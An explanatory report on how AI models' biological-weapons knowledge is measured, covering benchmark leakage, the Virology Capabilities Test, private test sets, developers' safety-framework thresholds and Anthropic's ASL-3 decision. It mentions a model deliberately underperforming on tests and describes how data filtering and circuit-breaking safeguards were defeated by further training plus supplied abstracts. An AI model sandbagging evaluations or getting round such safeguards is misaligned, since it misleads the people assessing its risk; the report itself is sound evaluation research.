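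A model can score well without the knowledge if test questions and their answers leak into its training data, because it may then know only which option is correct. *BenchMarker* searched the web for questions that appear together with their answers and found 47% of TruthfulQA. The real share may be higher, because the search tool missed many leaked questions that human searchers found, although 86% of the questions it flagged had leaked. Models tended to score higher on leaked questions than on the rest. The audit sensibly excludes pages that contain only the relevant fact, since a model that learned the fact from a scientific paper has the knowledge WMDP is meant to measure.

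Newer models may have been trained on WMDP's questions in this way. A high score from such a model is weaker evidence of knowledge than the same score on unpublished questions. The robust subset has the same problem because its questions are also public.

### Supplying the missing information

Even if the filtered models lacked the knowledge, someone could supply it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested how the models would then perform. They had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on hazardous topics. The questions were meant to be answerable from memory by an expert, hard for a non-expert, and trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Each model took the test twice, once "closed-book", with only the question, and once "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

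The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test, but did almost as well as the unfiltered baseline when they were given the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts without removing the ability to find the answer in a technical text.

The researchers also tried circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material. The treated models did badly even when the abstract contained the answer. But all the defences failed when the researchers first trained the models on hazardous papers and then supplied the abstract. Anyone who downloads a model can do both.

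In their summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers compare the open-book test to a search that always returns the right document. Real searches also return irrelevant, misleading and contradictory pages, so the test probably overstates what these small models could do with a search engine. The questions were also designed to be easy for a model that had the abstract, and did not require it to combine several papers or notice an error in one.

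Even so, the experiment undermines the inference that a system is safe because its model scores low on a closed-book test. The score measures what a model can recall unaided, but many people now use models that can search the web and read uploaded files. To conclude that such a system cannot supply hazardous knowledge, a developer must also assume that the information is unavailable, that the model would fail to find it, or that the model could not use what it found. The open-book test makes the last assumption hard to defend, at least for facts stated plainly in a text. It provides no evidence about the first two, because the researchers supplied the right document.

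O'Brien and colleagues counter that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about marginal risk, especially when the hard part is finding a fact. It is weaker when people can find the right paper but can't understand it or apply it to their own problem, since a model might help with that. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show how much a model would help.

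A low closed-book score is still useful for a model that runs without search or documents, if the model was not deliberately underperforming. A closed-book test understates what a system with search can provide, so the developer needs to test the whole system. But WMDP could overstate that system's knowledge because its questions are public, and *BenchMarker* points out that a model with web access can find a published question and repeat the answer. Lee and colleagues avoided both problems by giving their models web access and keeping their questions private, though this prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

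## The Virology Capabilities Test: questions about practical laboratory problems

Someone who has read the right paper can answer many WMDP questions but may still not know what to do when an experiment fails. In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues at SecureBio, working with the Center for AI Safety, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can help with such problems. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. VCT therefore gives evidence on whether a model can turn knowledge into usable advice, which WMDP hardly tests.

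### Writing and reviewing the questions

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. The team recruited only virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged almost six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team then dropped the questions that people without expertise could answer with a web search. This left 221 questions with an image and 101 with text only.

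The questions cover virology methods that could serve either beneficial research or misuse. The team left out general laboratory methods, along with a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. SecureBio says the test does not measure hazardousness as such, because researchers use all of these techniques every day for beneficial work. As with WMDP, anyone who draws conclusions about danger from the results has to assume that a model would do about as well on the omitted material.

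Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of skills useful in biological research. One part of LAB-Bench tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Real errors may differ from the inserted ones, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. VCT's writers drew on problems from their own work and aimed to test the tacit knowledge that people in a laboratory pass on in conversation.

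### Multi-select marking

VCT scores usually come from multi-select questions. The test-taker sees between four and ten statements and gets credit only for choosing every true statement and no false one. With five statements, each of which the test-taker can either choose or leave, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible answers. A blind guess is therefore right about 3% of the time. In general, for *n* statements:

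chance of a correct blind guess = 1 / 2ⁿ

A score of 22% on a four-option test is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so it gives no sign of knowledge. On five-statement questions, the same score is about seven times what guessing would achieve. Corrected for guessing, a score of 22.1% on five-statement questions corresponds to knowing about 20% of the answers, which would produce a score of about 40% on a four-option test.

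A VCT score of 22% can reflect more knowledge than even this comparison suggests, because a test-taker who judges four statements correctly and one wrongly gets no credit. If someone judges each statement separately and is right with probability *p*, their chance of getting a question with *n* statements right is *pⁿ*. The table shows how accurate they would have to be on single statements to score 22.1%, the experts' average, or 43.8%, the best model's score when the test came out.

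| Statements per question | Correct by blind guessing | Accuracy per statement for a score of 22.1% | Accuracy per statement for a score of 43.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 69% | 81% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 74% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 86% | 92% |

The model scored twice as high as the experts, but on five-statement questions this could reflect a difference of only 11 percentage points in accuracy on single statements. The calculation is rough, since the statements in a question often depend on each other. A measure that gives partial credit would help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used one for its human participants, counting how many statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer.

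Multi-select marking removes some of the shortcuts that inflate WMDP scores. A model can't find the answer by eliminating all the other options, although a statement's wording might still reveal whether it is true. But the test lists the possible explanations, whereas someone advising on a failed experiment would have to think of the right one.

All-or-nothing marking also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the answer key. If the key had the wrong answer for 2% of the statements, a flawless test-taker would score only about 90% on five-statement questions and 82% on ten-statement ones. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from the experts' key, and concluded that it needs another way to measure progress where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

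### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Test-taker | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | Original test, questions in each expert's speciality |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | Original test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | Original test |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | Original test |
| GPT-5.5 before release (April 2026) | 52.0% | Original test |
| "Latest models" in a 2026 press report | 55–61% | Not stated |
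| GLM-5.2, an open model | 56.4% | Revised test of July 2026, text only |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. SecureBio could not report the result until more than a year later. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short announcement of the test, cites this delay as a reason for more rigorous testing before launch. In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, which became the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test.

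Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the range of 55 to 61% but does not name the models. That range is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's statement that 52.0% was higher than the score of any leading model it had tested. The higher figures may come from models that SecureBio had not yet tested, from companies' own runs of the test, or from the text-only questions. Until someone identifies the models, 52.0% is the best-documented score on the full original test.

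The newest detailed results are in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which compares 13 open models on the revised test. The developers used only the 107 of its 279 questions that have no images. Experts scored 21.1% on these, while GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% and Beam 52%. With so few questions, a score of 52% could shift by nine or ten points either way depending on which questions the writers happened to include, so small gaps between models deserve little weight. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* also uses only text questions, the 101 from the original test, and reports that the model scored about the same as the experts. Both reports leave out the questions with images, although judging a result by eye is part of the practical skill the test is meant to measure.

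VCT is not yet saturated if the highest published scores are around 60%. But comparisons with experts no longer distinguish the leading models from one another, because they all score far above the human average.

### What it means to beat a virologist

An expert baseline is the score human specialists get on the same questions. SecureBio gave its experts only questions in areas they had named as their specialities, which favours them more than a random selection would. It reported that o3 beat 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered. Hindustan Times puts the number of experts at three dozen, so all but about two did worse than the model.

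The conditions were less favourable in other respects. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Virologists normally ask colleagues for help. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account remembers showing images and notebook pages to several people during a PhD before deciding what to try next, and says that VCT simulates this experience. The baseline therefore measures how experts perform without the help that the model is supposed to replace.

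A comparison with groups of experts would be fairer. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a March 2025 grant of $37,000 to measure how experts do on VCT when they work together. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models are on a par even with teams of top virologists. If so, the lack of colleagues explains much of the experts' low average.

The way the team selected questions also lowered human scores. It dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, so the experts' own searches were less likely to help them. It did not filter the questions against language models, and doing so with the leading models would have lowered their scores. This does not make the comparison wrong, since the questions on which search fails are the ones where a model could offer more than search does. But a gap this large between models and experts holds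 only for questions of this kind.

The experts' low average also raises doubts about what counts as a correct answer. SecureBio explains that each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual experts matched it less often than the team had expected. It suspects that models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists. This is plausible, and pooled advice may well be better than one person's. However, different laboratory methods can all work, and an expert who uses a method other than the consensus one would lose the point. A written test can only measure agreement with the consensus, and someone would have to repeat the experiments to find out how often the consensus is right.

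A score above the baseline is good evidence that a model can pick out the advice specialists would agree on, more often than one specialist working alone for half an hour. It does not show that the model is a better virologist, because the questions leave out planning, choosing what to observe and physical work. The expert average is also not the point at which a model becomes dangerous. A model that scored 15% might be useful to a beginner, and one that scored 60% might not help someone who cannot carry out its advice.

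### The case for the test

The strongest objection to using VCT to measure how much a model could help novices is that experts wrote the questions for other experts. The scenarios mention the relevant details in the correct terms, but a novice might not notice those details or know how to describe them. SecureBio accepts this "to some degree". It replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a novice to the point of needing expert advice, and that the questions cover the problems virologists think people are most likely to fail at without that advice.

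This makes VCT relevant even to someone who doubts that a model could guide a complete beginner. If the main obstacle is a few failures that only an experienced colleague could explain, a model that explains them removes an important barrier. The argument is strongest for people with some training, because they can describe what they see. For people with none, it assumes they can learn enough to get far enough to run into those failures. Novices with AI help scored about 28% on VCT, above the expert average, but they were answering the experts' questions rather than describing failures of their own.

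SecureBio also asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, but these were predictions, because none of them used language models in their work at the time. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, the summary of a talk by a member of SecureBio's team, reports that the team has confirmed AI-written protocols in a real laboratory. This is evidence that models can write workable instructions, but it doesn't show whether a higher VCT score leads to better laboratory results. Researchers could settle that only by comparing people's results with the scores of the models that helped them.

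Ho and Berg take a position between the two sides. They think that outscoring the experts on VCT lends "special credibility" to the claim that models could help amateurs, because the test is so hard and so focused on tacit knowledge, but they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from any test of this type. Their position is reasonable, because VCT makes it much harder to argue that models know only textbook facts, but the later steps in the chain need other evidence. Companies have added safeguards without waiting for that evidence. Hindustan Times reports that results like these influenced their recent decisions to do so, including Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.

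### Starting from the stages of a threat

VCT's writers asked what virologists find difficult. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) instead asked what an attacker would have to do. Their paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, the last of three on the project, describes a set of prompts derived from the stages of a biological threat.

Ackerman and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks on several grounds. The questions are unconnected, so they miss the links between parts of a threat. The benchmarks don't account for differences in skill between attackers. They concentrate on biology, although important parts of an attack are not biological, and they mostly test whether an answer is right, not whether a search engine would have supplied it. Many also leave out the pathogens of greatest concern. Ackerman and colleagues argue that this could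 mislead, because the public information about those pathogens differs from the information about harmless substitutes, and a model's abilities may differ as a result. Most of these criticisms apply to VCT, which covers only virology methods and leaves out the most hazardous material.

The team divided the threat into categories, then into elements, tasks and queries. From these it developed 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats, aiming to find prompts that ordinary search tools could not answer. The prompts require long, free-form responses and have no answer key. In a pilot, the researchers ran them on one open model, which they do not name because it refused so few requests. Fifteen experts in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations then rated 942 responses on how accurate, complete and novel they were, how likely a user would be to accept them, and how hazardous it would be to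 make them public.

This comes closer than VCT to testing the kind of help that matters, because the model has to produce the advice itself. The results can also show at which stage of a threat the model helps most. But the experts judged whether a response was correct without anyone trying it, and they guessed how a user would react. In VCT, specialists working alone often missed the consensus in their own field, which is some reason to doubt these ratings, although recognising good advice may be easier than answering a hard question. Each expert rated about 200 to 400 responses, so each response received roughly three to six ratings. Averaging these should remove some individual error, but a company would need new expert ratings for every new model, whereas a program can mark VCT.

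*BioVeil MATRIX (2026)*, a later study of risks from biological AI systems, calls the framework an important step towards more realistic threat scenarios. Its main criticism is that the framework still assesses each task separately and has no explicit scale for how far a response would take someone towards causing harm. For its own comparison, the study chose WMDP as the most standard benchmark available, which suggests that researchers are slow to move away from established benchmarks.

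SecureBio has since adopted part of the same idea. *ABC-Bench (2026)*, its test of AI agents that use software tools, recommends choosing tasks that match individual steps on a pathway to harm, so that the combined results indicate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. This estimate can only be as accurate as the list of steps. It also needs to account for errors in one step that spoil the next, which would not show up if each step were tested separately from a clean starting point.

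### Private tests and outside checking

SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes three other question sets, which SecureBio keeps private. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. Both use multi-select questions. World Class Biology has very advanced questions with free-form answers. Graders mark each answer against a list of points that it must contain or avoid.

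| Test | Expert reference score | GPT-5.5 before release | Range of 13 open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology | 33% | 56.2% | 43.2–59.3% |
| Human Pathogen | 31% | 64.7% | 48.3–61% |

The scores for the experts and the open models come from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and GPT-5.5's from SecureBio. Every model again scored higher than the experts. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, while biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14%. The models' lead over experts therefore does not depend on having statements to choose from, although the tests also differ in their questions and marking.

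Refusals complicate these results more than they do for WMDP. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. The Beam report counts any answer that does not match the key as wrong and does not identify refusals on this test. A very knowledgeable model that refused most questions could therefore score close to zero, and someone who saw only the score might conclude that it posed no danger. Low scores on tests with sensitive questions should be reported with the refusal rate.

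Such questions are best kept private, because published questions end up in training data and some of these could help an attacker. SecureBio keeps a reserve set that it shares with nobody, and compares models' scores on it with their scores on the other questions. It also adds marked strings of text to its tests to help it find leaks. When it runs a private test for a company, it withholds the answers and reports only overall results, so that the company cannot work on particular questions. Companies may not train on any part of its tests.

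The drawback is that outsiders can't check the questions. *Deep Ignorance* could find the shortcuts in WMDP only because WMDP's questions are public. Critics of VCT can't look for similar shortcuts, dispute the answer key or judge whether a scenario is realistic. Readers have to rely on SecureBio, which writes the tests and runs many of the assessments. In some cases it also accepts money from companies to cover its costs, though it says that no payment depends on the results.

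SecureBio tries to make up for this by publishing its own reports alongside the companies' and not letting developers remove unfavourable findings. It also runs a public dashboard of scores, with every model tested under the same settings. These practices help outsiders compare models, but they cannot reveal a fault in the questions that affects every model alike.

Some checks would not require publishing anything sensitive. The owner of a private test could run the experiment that exposed the shortcuts in WMDP and publish the resulting percentage without revealing any questions. Independent virologists could also review a sample of questions under a confidentiality agreement and report how often they dispute the answer key. Ho and Berg make a similar point about AI companies' own tests, whose published descriptions often omit details that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores.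 The danger of helping an attacker is unlikely to fully explain those omissions.

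## Safety frameworks that tie benchmark scores to decisions

A high score on WMDP or VCT has consequences only if a developer has a gate, which is a rule that ties a test result to a decision about training, safeguards or release. Developers publish their gates in their safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers with such a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's count that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. Nine also state conditions for halting a release.

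A company that decides how it will act on a model's test scores before running the test will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But it also has to decide what such a result would mean, so it must answer every question about the test's validity before seeing any scores.

### The parts of a gate

To build a gate, a company has to:

1. name a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon;
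2. describe the capability that would make the harm more likely, such as coaching a beginner through laboratory work;
3. choose a test of that capability;
4. set a line on the test;
5. state what will happen on each side of the line.

The first two steps usually rely on threat modelling. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes this as identifying, analysing and quantifying possible threats, usually with specialists' help. The last step need not stop a release. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a model that reaches a biological threshold may need further tests, stronger safeguards or both.

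*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, describes a safety gate as an if-then rule: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, the company's safeguards must meet a set standard, such as resisting 99.9% of jailbreaks. If the company can't meet that standard, it should pause development or release until it can. The company should also leave a safety margin and use a risk model to show that the risk level and safeguard standard together keep danger below a stated maximum.

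Few companies come close to this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that hasn't stated how much risk it would accept has no basis for deriving a threshold score on a test, so it can only choose one that seems reasonable.

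Cohere, the company with the lowest score, left out the first step for the most severe harms. It does not track biological weapons risk because, it says, existing research leaves out the stages of an attack beyond access to information and does not systematically compare models with the internet. It considers a new model ready to launch if tests show no significant decline from previous versions. Cohere's criticism applies to many knowledge tests, but doubting that a test measures danger is not evidence that the danger is absent. Comparing a new model with an earlier one also does not help if nobody checked whether the earlier one was dangerous.

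### Cheap benchmarks before deeper tests

Benchmarks are cheap to run, so a developer can use them to decide whether it needs expensive tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models trail the leading ones. Under the template, a company may treat a model as safe from catastrophic misuse if the model scores below a set threshold on every listed test of general ability or related to a hazard, and has had no special training on biological or chemical data. If the model doesn't meet all of these conditions, the company moves on to deeper tests.

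Two of the hazard tests concern biology. One is the part of LAB-Bench about laboratory protocols, on which human experts score 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. The other is BioLP-bench, in which a model has to find a mistake that would make a protocol fail. Experts average 38.4% on it and GPT-4o scored 20%. METR lets each company set its own threshold scores, but says they should be well below the scores of both the experts and the leading models of early 2024.

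For the deeper tests, METR suggests having people without expertise attempt safe laboratory tasks with and without the model. The company developing the model also looks for tasks that a model with the dangerous capability could do, and checks whether its model fails them even after serious attempts to elicit the capability, including further training. If the company can't rule out the capability this way, it has to add safeguards or halt development and release.

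This design uses benchmarks to rule out dangerous capabilities, the purpose they suit best. METR calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities and sets thresholds low to allow for that. It also asks companies to publish two scores for each hazard. The lower is the score below which a company is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability, and the higher is its best estimate of how a model with the capability would perform. A result between the two is inconclusive.

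The biology screen has two weaknesses. First, both tests are about faults in protocols, so they would probably both miss a dangerous model that is good at planning but poor at finding such faults. If each test missed 5% of dangerous models, the share missed by both could be much closer to 5% than to the 0.25% expected if the misses were unrelated. Second, the thresholds are below the scores of early 2024, so almost every large new model probably now goes on to the deeper tests, which is cautious but saves little money.

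Published summaries of frameworks may leave out how the screening works. G42, an Abu Dhabi company that developed its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* with METR and SaferAI, lists biological threats and four levels of safeguards in its online summary, but no tests.

### Numerical lines

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory sets a yellow line for each risk as an early warning and a red line to mark an intolerable level. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model routinely and monitor it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control the release, and beyond the red line it should suspend development or release.

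The laboratory applied this scheme to 18 models from seven developers, all available by July 2025. It reported that no model had crossed a red line. Although the lines were fixed in advance, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and it said that firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. It was also testing other organisations' models, so a yellow result did not oblige their developers to do anything.

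Developers often base their warning thresholds on human performance. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), for example, uses 52 questions about laboratory protocols that 12 experts with doctorates also answered. The threshold is the experts' 80th percentile, so a model must outscore about ten of the twelve to cross it. Its position therefore depends on the scores of two or three people. With 52 questions, a score of around 50% is also uncertain by up to about 14 percentage points either way. More experts and more questions would solve both problems, but they would not show why danger should begin at the 80th percentile.

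A framework can also contain both benchmarks and numerical limits without connecting them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) lists VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench and a cybersecurity benchmark, but sets no threshold on any of them. Its two numerical limits concern behaviour. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and its answers must be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. The WMDP score of one of xAI's Grok models could therefore rise from 50% to 90% without crossing either limit.

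The limit on restricted answers sets a requirement for the safeguards. It applies to every model, so xAI does not need to decide how much knowledge is dangerous. But a rate of 1 in 20 may still allow someone who keeps trying to get an answer. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse one question every time and answer another every time, so the actual risk depends on which questions the model answers.

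By June 2026, xAI had dropped these details. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company says it may use public and internal benchmarks, but it names none and sets no score as a limit. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Dropping the details may be a reasonable response to saturated benchmarks. However, Stelling and colleagues found that companies have sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from sensible revision unless a company explains its changes.

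Publishing a threshold can also give developers a target. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that this happens with limits on the computing power used to train a model, and that any single number will miss some harmful systems and catch some harmless ones. Benchmark scores are at least as open to this problem. For example, a company that has to stay below a threshold on WMDP could use unlearning to lower its model's score by more than it reduces the danger.

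### Thresholds in words

The largest developers often describe a dangerous capability in words and decide later which test results would show it. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Neither threshold includes a benchmark or a score, so the company has to judge what counts as "sufficient" uplift or a "reasonably" well-defended target.

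Google's threshold concerns harm beyond what attackers could cause without generative AI, while OpenAI's concerns what the model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google's. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its earlier policy described a dangerous level of cyber ability but left the exact threshold and the safeguards undecided, and the company dropped the category in February 2026. It still runs cyber tests, but under its policy no result would commit it to adding safeguards.

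A company that describes its threshold in words can switch to a better test when a benchmark saturates or leaks, without moving the threshold. But outsiders can't predict or check the company's decision, especially when the tests are private. Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" applied to actions as serious as pausing development.

Anterola and colleagues want to translate these descriptions into a common unit, expected harm. For each route to an attack, they calculate:

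expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. That gives one success per century on average, and a model that tripled each group's chance would add two more. To derive a score threshold from a risk limit, a company would need to know how the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success change as scores rise.

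Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biology and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold. They did produce figures for cyberattacks, but they describe the values they used as illustrative.

Their method also accounts for how a company releases a model. Added harm is lower if only vetted users have access, and can be higher if anyone can download the model. The same benchmark score could therefore be acceptable for a restricted service but too high for an open-weight release.

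### How a result changes the odds

Suppose 95% of dangerous models score above a framework's threshold, but so do 30% of harmless ones. A score above the threshold then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. A score below it multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.70, or about 0.07.

If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, 95 dangerous and 270 harmless models score above the line, so 26% of the models above it are dangerous. The other 5 dangerous models and 630 harmless ones score below the line, so only 0.8% of the models there are dangerous. A low score is therefore quite reassuring, while a high score mainly shows that the model needs a closer look.

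If the test has saturated, so that 90% of harmless models also score above the threshold, a high score multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by only 1.06, and a low score multiplies them by 0.5. The table also includes a much harder test, which few harmless models pass but many dangerous ones fail.

| Test | Dangerous models above the line | Harmless models above the line | Effect of a high score on the odds | Effect of a low score on the odds |
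|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful screen | 95% | 30% | × 3.2 | × 0.07 |
| Saturated test | 95% | 90% | × 1.06 | × 0.5 |
| Hard test | 60% | 2% | × 30 | × 0.41 |

With the saturated test, 10.5% of the models above the line are dangerous, compared with 5.3% of those below it. These rates are so close that a company would rarely have reason to treat the two groups differently. Safeguards that fully prevent the harm are worth their cost when the harm multiplied by the probability of danger exceeds that cost. For a model above the saturated test's line, the harm must therefore be more than about 10 times as costly as the safeguards, and for one below it, about 19 times. With the useful screen, these thresholds are about 4 and 127 times. The test result can change the decision only when the harm falls between the two thresholds, and that range is much narrower with the saturated test.

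Raising the threshold does little for a saturated test, because dangerous and harmless models all score near the top. A different kind of test may help more. SecureBio assessed an unreleased model that scored above every human expert on question-based tests. Its results were strong but less conclusive on tasks that required it to use biological software.

No one can fill in the table with real figures, because there is no set of known dangerous models to try a test on. Danger also comes in degrees. But a company that uses a gate still makes assumptions about these percentages, and it could at least state them.

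### Working backwards from a convincing test

Developers have usually made tests harder one step at a time, from textbook facts to questions that resist a web search, then to questions about failed experiments. At each stage, a sceptic can point to something the test leaves out. A model might eventually pass every available test while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify costly safeguards or a pause. If the model were dangerous, no better test would be ready to convince them.

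One proposal is to start with a test that would persuade sceptics and then build the closest practical version. In the ideal test, people without expertise would attempt a relatively harmless counterpart of the whole task, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each participant would have $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory, and would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the hands-on skills alone. This test would cover nearly every step that a written test leaves out.

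Such a trial would cost far more than a benchmark, and any warning would come later. While researchers recruit participants and run three months of laboratory work, the company may release the model or train a stronger one. A model is also likely to pass an easy test long before it passes a hard one, so a company that waits for the hard test may add safeguards too late.

Even in this trial, the designers would have to decide whether a 5% success rate among beginners with AI was enough to cause alarm, or whether the threshold should be 50%. If the groups with and without AI both did well, the danger would be serious, but safeguards on the model would do little to reduce it.

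The table supports using both kinds of test in sequence. The useful screen clears 635 of the 1,000 models and sends 365 to the hard test. If the two tests make unrelated errors, about 62 of those 365 pass the hard test and 57 of the 62 are dangerous, so a pass is strong evidence that a model is dangerous. But about 303 fail the hard test, and 38 of them, or about 13%, are also dangerous.

How a company treats this middle group matters more than where exactly it draws either line. A company that waits for proof of danger would release all 303 without extra safeguards, while one that requires proof of safety would add safeguards to all of them, though most would not need them. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the risk, whereas the developers of Nova Premier, Code World Model and Beam judged their releases to be within acceptable limits.

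### The Threshold Exceedance Framework

A third option, between a score line and a loosely worded threshold, is to fix the design of a human study in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) does this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, and the rest at Nemesys Insights.

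They turned the wording common to several companies' frameworks into criteria a study can check. A "non-expert" in biology, for example, has passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. The planned attack must be able to cause at least 100 casualties. "Material uplift" means an improvement over public tools that is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

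Participants wrote attack plans under one of three conditions:

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Search engine only | Revises the plan with the model |
| Control | Search engine only | Does not take part |
| Treatment | Model | Does not take part |

Specialists rated each plan's accuracy, completeness and the chance that each stage would succeed, without knowing which group the plan came from. The researchers compared the first-day plans of people with and without the model to measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch. They also compared the crossover group's two plans to measure how much it helped people improve an existing plan.

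The model's instructions were sometimes rated as highly as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. This matters for any gate based on a knowledge test because it suggests that a model can explain a subject like an expert without measurably improving the plans people make with its help. Gupta and colleagues therefore separate preliminary warning signs from confirmed findings of risk.

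The study confirmed no uplift in biology, but it may have missed a small effect. The participants only wrote plans, so the specialists had to estimate what would happen if someone carried them out. The comparison across two days could also overstate the model's contribution, because people often improve a plan when they return to it, and the control group did not come back to show how much they would improve without the model. These problems can be fixed, and because the criteria are public, another team could repeat the study with a different model.

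### Legal pressure to justify a line

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and signing the accompanying Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk they identify, base them on evidence such as evaluations and risk models, and explain how the thresholds guide their decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, describes this commitment in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

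This commitment does not require a company to use a benchmark score, but it makes an unexplained score hard to defend. The threshold has to express an acceptable level of risk, so a company that chose 60% on a biology test would need to show what that score means for risk. In Kane's terms, it would need evidence for the step from test performance to the real world. Anterola and colleagues did not find enough evidence for a biological threshold, which suggests this would be difficult. The word "measurable" may still lead companies to favour scores, because they are the easiest thing to measure.

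The threat of fines under California's law, however, gives companies a reason to keep their safety commitments vague unless regulators also insist on measurable ones. According to Stelling and colleagues, the law provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A violation would be much easier to prove if a company had promised not to release any model scoring above 60% than if it had promised to weigh all the evidence.

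## Claude Opus 4: stronger safeguards because risk could not be ruled out

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections for its new model Claude Opus 4 than it had used for any earlier model (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). The company said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, though it did not claim that the model could do so.

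### When Anthropic's policy requires more protection

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Every Anthropic model before Claude Opus 4 ran under ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests and guarding their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its protections must withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

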